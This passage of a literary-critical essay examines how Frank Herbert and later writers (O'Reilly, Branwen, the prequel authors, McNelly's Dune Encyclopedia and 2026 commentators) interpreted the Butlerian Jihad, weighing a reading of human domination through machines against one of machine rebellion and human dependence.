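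The source is a speech Herbert gave at the University of California, Los Angeles, which The Augustry dates to 17 April 1985. The site's extracts include the remarks about the label, Kennedy and Nixon, but not the opening words about why he wrote the series. The label was something of a stock joke by then. He made the joke about messiahs in a television interview recorded soon after the film came out in December 1984, and again when Neil Gaiman interviewed him for the magazine *Space Voyager*. He offered it to Gaiman as an explanation of where *Dune* came from, so the popular version doesn't misrepresent him. But he said all of this about twenty years after the novel, so the 1969 and 1977 statements are better evidence of what he had in mind when he wrote it.

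In the television interview, Herbert also connected leaders with machines. He said people respond to leaders by an instinct that goes back to tribal life, and that this has become very dangerous because "technology has given us the tools of self-destruction". If those tools end up with "sick leaders", "we're really in trouble". He was presumably thinking more of weapons than computers, but as in Mohiam's line, the danger combines a powerful tool with a population that lets someone else decide how to use it. He told Gaiman that anyone who blames the tool must be "pretty dense", since an axe doesn't cut down a forest by itself.

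### Did the revolt work?

Herbert doesn't seem to have told any interviewer whether he thought the Jihad had succeeded. He said he gave the Imperium a classic feudal system so that "the lines of power" would be clear, but that was a storytelling choice, not a judgment on the revolt. He also distrusted bans in general. "Laws to control things invariably strengthen the powers that oppose that control," he told the writer Charles Platt, in an interview that The Augustry also quotes. Beyond these remarks, his view of the Jihad's success has to be inferred from the plot.

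The revolt made people develop their own abilities. Herbert thought the Mentats' talent had some basis in reality. His grandmother, a Kentucky woman who could not read, entertained the children with feats of arithmetic, and he told O'Reilly that she inspired the idea.

But the people of the Imperium have also come to depend on new things. The Guild's navigators need spice, a drug found only on Arrakis, to see a safe path between the stars. Near the end of *Dune*, Paul reflects that the Guild has specialised for so long that it has become "a parasite", as O'Reilly quotes him, and that its navigators always choose the safe course, which leads "ever downward into stagnation". When two of them admit that they can't foresee the outcome of the coming battle, the Emperor wonders whether they have "lost the use of their eyes and their reason". Paul then threatens to destroy the spice, and the Guild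 has to obey him. The episode closely follows Mohiam's pattern, even though nobody in it uses a thinking machine, because the navigators' dependence on spice puts them at the mercy of the man who controls it.

The Fremen depend on Paul in much the same way. They let him decide for them, and their holy war in his name kills sixty-one billion people, by his own estimate in *Dune Messiah*. Herbert calls that war a jihad too, a parallel readers can hardly miss, but he never says what they should make of it.

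Mohiam also reflects poorly on the revolt. In *Dune Messiah*, Paul offers to let the Bene Gesserit have a child of his by artificial insemination. She is appalled, because she thinks the lessons of the Jihad forbid any suggestion that "men might be bred on the level of animals". Yet her order has been breeding people for generations. She has turned a principle about human dignity into a rule about technique, and the rule doesn't stop her from using people.

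Darwi Odrade, a Bene Gesserit leader in the last two novels, realises that she has "touched on the force that had powered the Butlerian Jihad", namely "mob motivation". Branwen uses the phrase against the robot-war reading, on the grounds that people fighting for survival don't need a mob to motivate them. The phrase may also mean that many of the rebels had given their judgement to a crowd when they smashed the machines. Odrade doesn't say that, but it would fit the "fanatical crusade" of Herbert's glossary, and it would help explain why a war against thinking machines left so many people ready to obey a duke or a messiah.

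If the problem is obedience, banning a machine only removes one of the things people obey. Herbert used a similar idea in "Cease Fire", a 1958 story that O'Reilly discusses. A soldier invents a device that can detonate explosives from a distance and believes he has ended war, but his superiors expect the next war to be fought with swords, poison and germs.

Herbert's proposals for real governments would have restricted rulers but not machines. He wanted short terms of office, and review committees of thirteen citizens who would have sweeping powers for one year and could never serve again. Members would be chosen at random from the people who had voted in the last election, and he pointed out that "we could do this easily now with computers".

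## How have critics and later writers read the revolt?

Unlike most interpreters of the Butlerian Jihad, Tim O'Reilly could put questions to Herbert. For *Frank Herbert* (1981), he read all of Herbert's novels, stories and essays, interviewed him several times and, "in a small way", became his friend. O'Reilly later wrote that he had wanted to be an enthusiast rather than a critic. His interpretation of the revolt is well informed and sympathetic, but he presents it as his own rather than as something Herbert told him.

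### A science of the subjective

In *The Hero*, the fourth chapter of his book, O'Reilly thinks Herbert was showing more than a popular revulsion against thinking machines. He calls the Jihad "the birth agony of a new science of the subjective", meaning a disciplined way of using one's own awareness as a source of knowledge.

In one of his examples, a patient with a fever believes the thermometer, "not his own discomfort". In another, millions of people doubt their own addition and give in to the "magical certainty" of a calculator. In O'Reilly's account, the Bene Gesserit, the Mentats and the Guild's navigators broke this habit and learned to trust "their own inner awareness".

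He doesn't mean that people should simply go by their feelings. Herbert liked to talk about students learning to read X-ray plates, who expect to find something and so "see things that are not there". The Bene Gesserit train themselves to notice how they select and label what they perceive, so they can catch details that other people filter out, such as a slight tension in someone's shoulders.

This supports the domination reading because it suggests why people would submit to "other men with machines". Someone who always believes the thermometer can't object when it is wrong, or when the person reading it out is lying. O'Reilly doesn't draw that political conclusion. When he discusses the revolt, he quotes Mohiam on the schools that followed it but leaves out her line about enslavement. The only oppressors he mentions there are those in Herbert's 1968 newspaper article.

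O'Reilly also says little about the power that the new science gave to the people who mastered it, although his own interviews contain a good example. To explain the Voice, Herbert asked him to imagine making a man angry over the telephone. The man was a First World War sergeant who had gone home to a small Midwestern town and joined his father's business. "Simplest thing in the world!" Herbert said, and added that anyone who knew a person well enough could control him by tone and choice of words. The schools that replaced the computers taught a refined version of this skill to a small elite. O'Reilly does find the Bene Gesserit arrogant, but mainly because they think they can plan a safe future for humanity.

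*Dune* supports O'Reilly's reading only in part. The commandment bans machines that resemble a mind, so it doesn't cover a thermometer. O'Reilly writes that the Bene Gesserit reject all reliance on devices as a substitute for subjective knowledge, but he groups them with the navigators, who can't do their work without a drug.

One of Herbert's answers fits badly with the idea that the revolt gave birth to the Bene Gesserit. In 1980 Willis McNelly interviewed him for an encyclopedia of the *Dune* universe and asked whether the order began before or after the Jihad. "Oh far before," Herbert replied, according to the transcripts in The Augustry's *Frank Herbert Fullerton Archival Audio*. He imagined the order starting as something like a women's liberation movement. In *Dune*, however, Mohiam tells Paul that people founded the schools after the revolt. Herbert may have changed his mind or forgotten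 what he had written. In the 1980 version, the revolt gave an opportunity to a discipline that already existed.

### Branwen's two claims

Gwern Branwen has argued that the revolt was a war against people who used machines, not against machines acting for themselves. He has also argued that the deeper danger was dependence. If people let software think for them, their abilities would wither, and eventually they would face a plague, a civil war or some other shock that they could no longer handle. *Dune notes* contains a shorter version of this argument, that machines which become "a crutch and a replacement for thinking" do threaten humanity's existence, "but not because of shooting laser eyes".

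Branwen distinguishes machines like the forklift, which is harmless because nobody was ever going to lift two tons by hand, from computers that plan an economy or pilot a starship, which take over work through which people could have developed. This is a sensible explanation of why the Imperium kept its ships and banned its computers, though Herbert never states it explicitly.

Unlike the domination claim, the dependence claim doesn't require an oppressor. A society could lose the ability to cope without its machines even if they belonged to everyone, or to kind and honest owners. The two problems also need different remedies, since giving everyone a computer might end the domination but could make the dependence worse.

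Both claims can be true, because the first is about what people suffered before the revolt and the second is about why giving up the machines mattered. Mohiam mentions both slavery and a crutch. But Branwen's claim about dependence goes well beyond Mohiam's, which never suggests that humanity might die out. That danger becomes central only in the sequels, where Leto tells his father that without his plan "humans will be extinguished".

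The sequels also make it hard to see the ban as the cure. After ten thousand years without computers, the Imperium was stagnant, and its ruling groups had too much to lose to want change. *Dune notes* points out that new machines able to do the navigators' work then broke the Guild's monopoly, which helped humanity scatter too widely for any one enemy to destroy. It concludes that Herbert opposed "stasis and poverty and lack of growth" and never thought machines were only harmful, which agrees with his enthusiasm for home computers. The dependence claim therefore describes a danger Herbert took seriously, but it doesn't show that he thought a ban would remove it.

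### The war against Omnius

The popular image of the Jihad as a robot war comes mostly from *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) and its sequels, by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, but their story begins with humans using machines to rule other humans. In the prologue, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, the people of an old empire let machines do their everyday tasks until they "ceased to think, or dream...or truly live". Twenty ambitious humans, who call themselves the Titans, take advantage of this. One of them reprograms the empire's obedient machines with human traits, including the ambition to conquer, and the Titans rule through these machines for a century.

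Then a Titan named Xerxes, who wants more time for his pleasures, gives his computer network too much access. The network seizes his planet and then all the others, names itself Omnius, and makes the Titans its servants. It has ruled for a thousand years by the time of the Jihad.

The prequels include all of Mohiam's history. People stop thinking, and other people with machines enslave them. Xerxes even repeats the original mistake by handing over his work in the hope of being free. But the rebels in the prequels are fighting Omnius, long after the human masters have lost their empire. If Frank Herbert had this in mind, Mohiam's explanation is very strange, because it accounts for the revolt by describing rulers who had already lost power.

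Herbert's own novels give the robot-war reading some support. The glossary mentions "conscious robots", and the line in *Dune Messiah* about guidance by an artificial intelligence may also support it. But even if that line refers to humanity, "guided" fits the lazy old empire of the prologue much better than the tyranny of Omnius.

*Dune notes* also discusses the Ixians, a people who go on building forbidden technology. Herbert writes that they made devices "in the image of the mind", which was "the very thing which had ignited the Jihad's destruction and slaughter". Branwen takes this to mean that people rebelled because such machines existed, not because of anything the machines had done. That is the natural reading, but Herbert could also be summarizing a longer story. After a war with intelligent machines, people might well blame the decision to build them.

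Siona's vision in *God Emperor of Dune* is harder to reconcile with the view that Herbert had no interest in murderous machines. Siona, a young rebel whom Leto tests in the desert, sees "seeking machines" closing in on people who cower in burrows, amid "the smell of blood and entrails", with no escape anywhere. Herbert published the novel a year after he and Barnard had laughed at the fear of computer intelligence.

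But Siona sees a possible future, which Leto has spent thousands of years trying to prevent. Branwen connects her vision with a passage in which Leto thinks about Ixian attempts to build hunter-seekers, a type of assassination device, that could guide themselves and adapt. People would therefore have made these machines, although nobody in the vision seems to be controlling them. The vision shows that Herbert considered a robot war a good subject for fiction, and it may have encouraged his successors to write one, but it isn't evidence that one had already happened. Leto remembers the Jihad through his ancestors, so a past war of extermination would have been the obvious precedent for him to cite. When he explains the Jihad, he talks about a "machine-attitude" instead.

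### The dispute over Herbert's notes

The prequels would deserve more weight if they followed Frank Herbert's plans, and his successors have often said that they do. *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"* (D Pope, 2010), a fan's post on a forum hostile to the new books, collects a decade of their statements. In 1999 Anderson said that Herbert's papers included "some back-history on the Butlerian Jihad". In 2002 he said the notes gave a broad outline of the great events behind the *Dune* universe "but none of the details". Herbert's grandson Byron Merritt said in 2003 that his grandfather had "only hinted about" that period, which gave the authors plenty of leeway. A year later, he said that the basic history came "straight out of my grandfather's notes".

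The fans on the forum are suspicious because the details given about Frank Herbert's notes keep changing. Brian Herbert spoke of 1,300 pages of notes and Anderson of 3,000. In 2006, Brian Herbert said his father's outline for a seventh *Dune* novel was about two and a half pages long, but in 2009 he said it was thirty. These discrepancies don't show that the notes are fake, since they could come from careless talk during years of publicity. Most of them concern the seventh novel and have little to do with the Jihad.

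*Dune notes* includes an objection to how Frank Herbert's successors explained Daniel and Marty, a mysterious old couple in his last *Dune* novel. The two appear to be highly developed Face Dancers, a race of shape-shifters, but the successors revealed them to be Omnius and the robot Erasmus. If the objection is right, the successors were willing to put their own machine villains into his unfinished story, and they could have done the same with its distant past.

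Anderson's 2002 remark is probably the most useful, because he concedes a good deal in it. If Herbert left a broad outline and no details, the existence of notes doesn't establish that Omnius, the Titans or the thousand years of machine rule were his ideas. Nobody in the interviews that D Pope collected quotes a sentence by Frank Herbert that would settle the question.

### The Dune Encyclopedia

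An earlier version of the revolt appeared while Herbert was alive, in *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), which McNelly edited. SF Encyclopedia's *McNelly, Willis E* calls it his "strangest work" because it is written as a reference book published about 5,000 years after Paul's birth. Its fictional editor warns that it is "not designed as a definitive study" (quoted in iiab.live's *The Dune Encyclopedia*), so its history may be wrong even within the fiction.

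In this version, Jehanne Butler, a priestess and Bene Gesserit, starts the Jihad. Her training lets her sense the health of the child she is carrying. According to Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, she wakes from an anaesthetic and learns that the hospital has aborted the child, supposedly because it was malformed, but she knows it was healthy. Her investigation leads her to the hospital's director, the first self-programming computer on her planet, which has been acting in secret.

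McNelly explained where this came from in a newsgroup discussion. ger (1999), in *Butlerian Jihad&J. Butler*, had suggested that the revolt was named after Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. McNelly replied that he wasn't sure Herbert had any particular Butler in mind. He recalled that the story of the aborted child was "entirely my own" and said he had named Jehanne after Joan of Arc. He added that the prequel he and Herbert planned would have followed the *Encyclopedia*'s story in general terms.

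If Herbert approved that outline, he was willing to put his name to a Jihad that began with a computer harming people on its own initiative. This is the best evidence from outside his novels for a machine villain, but it depends on McNelly's memory of conversations, often by telephone, from at least thirteen years earlier. Herbert was also relaxed about letting other people fill in his universe. On the 1980 tapes he cheerfully lets McNelly's contributors invent tarot cards, and he does not object to their making up Reverend Mothers.

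The computer in Jehanne's story has power over patients because somebody put it in charge of a hospital, so it isn't much like Omnius. The story is mostly about people who handed a machine decisions they should have kept, which is close to the preacher's complaint in *Children of Dune* that machines can't set human guidelines. It also agrees with what Herbert told McNelly in 1980 on at least one detail, since Jehanne belongs to a Bene Gesserit order that exists before the revolt.

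In the 2002 prequel novel, the war begins after the robot Erasmus kills Serena Butler's young son. If McNelly invented the idea of a mother whose child is killed by a machine, the central event of the prequels may owe more to him than to Frank Herbert's notes. The similarity could also be a coincidence, or Herbert could have written the idea down while he and McNelly were planning their book.

In the same discussion, McNelly said that Herbert was "certainly referring to the Luddite anti-machine uprising" in Britain. The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s because employers were using it to cut their wages and replace skilled work. The comparison therefore favours reading the Jihad as a revolt against human domination through machines rather than against conscious machines, but McNelly doesn't explain why he was so certain.

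### A convenient way to remove the computers

Other writers think Herbert included the revolt mainly for practical reasons. Settecase says Herbert introduced it to explain the absence of robots and set up the Mentats. Villar (2026), in *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI*, writes that Herbert "deliberately suppressed the advance of technology" so that he could tell a human story. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* calls the revolt "a clever way to bypass" the problem of artificial intelligence in the distant future and concentrate on power and society.

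This is surely part of the truth. Herbert was open about using ideas he didn't believe in. In a speech on the 1980 tapes, he said computers would never think, "at least not the way we do", and added that he might use the idea for a story. He seems to have worked out other parts of his universe more fully than the Jihad. He told McNelly that Arrakis had roughly one sandworm for every sixty kilometres, but when McNelly mentioned the Jihad in a question about the Bene Gesserit, Herbert gave only a rough date.

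Still, the practical explanation explains why Herbert included a revolt, but not why he had Mohiam say that people had used machines to enslave other people. He could have removed the computers with a shortage of materials, a lost science or a robot uprising, and the plot of *Dune* would have worked much as it does.

*Popular Science* accepts both explanations. It says that reliance on machines had produced a ruling class of technocrats, and that people feared those who "designed and controlled the AI". This is close to the domination reading but more specific than the novel, in which Mohiam doesn't say that the "other men" with machines had designed them.

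### Readings from 2026

By autumn 2026, the domination reading was common enough for writers to mention it in passing. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, describes the Jihad as an uprising against both the machines and the men who had used them to dominate other people, which fairly summarizes Mohiam and the glossary combined. Yet he argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe took their script from *Dune*, and he treats the series as a story for those who imagine "machines run amok". That describes the prequels and perhaps Siona's vision, but it doesn't follow from his own summary of the revolt. He also quotes a 2014 post by Elon Musk saying that Herbert "advocates placing limits on machine intelligence". Herbert's characters do, but in 1980 Herbert and Barnard argued that a ban would only drive computers underground.

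Ian Johnson, a software engineer, took the title of his book *Other Men With Machines* (2026) from Mohiam's line. In the book's description (Leanpub, 2026), he treats the first half of her remark as a warning about one's own mind and takes the second half as his subject. He writes that in her account "the machines never acted at all". She does leave them passive, but she doesn't say that they never acted. Johnson is closest to Herbert when he writes that institutions accept a system's output because checking it costs money and deferring to it is free, which resembles Herbert and Barnard's complaint about people who hide behind "computer error". He departs from Mohiam when he says that such a tyranny can arise without anyone intending it, since she speaks of men who enslaved others, which sounds deliberate. But Johnson calls *Dune* "the lens and the vocabulary here, not the evidence", so his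 argument doesn't depend on having read Herbert correctly.
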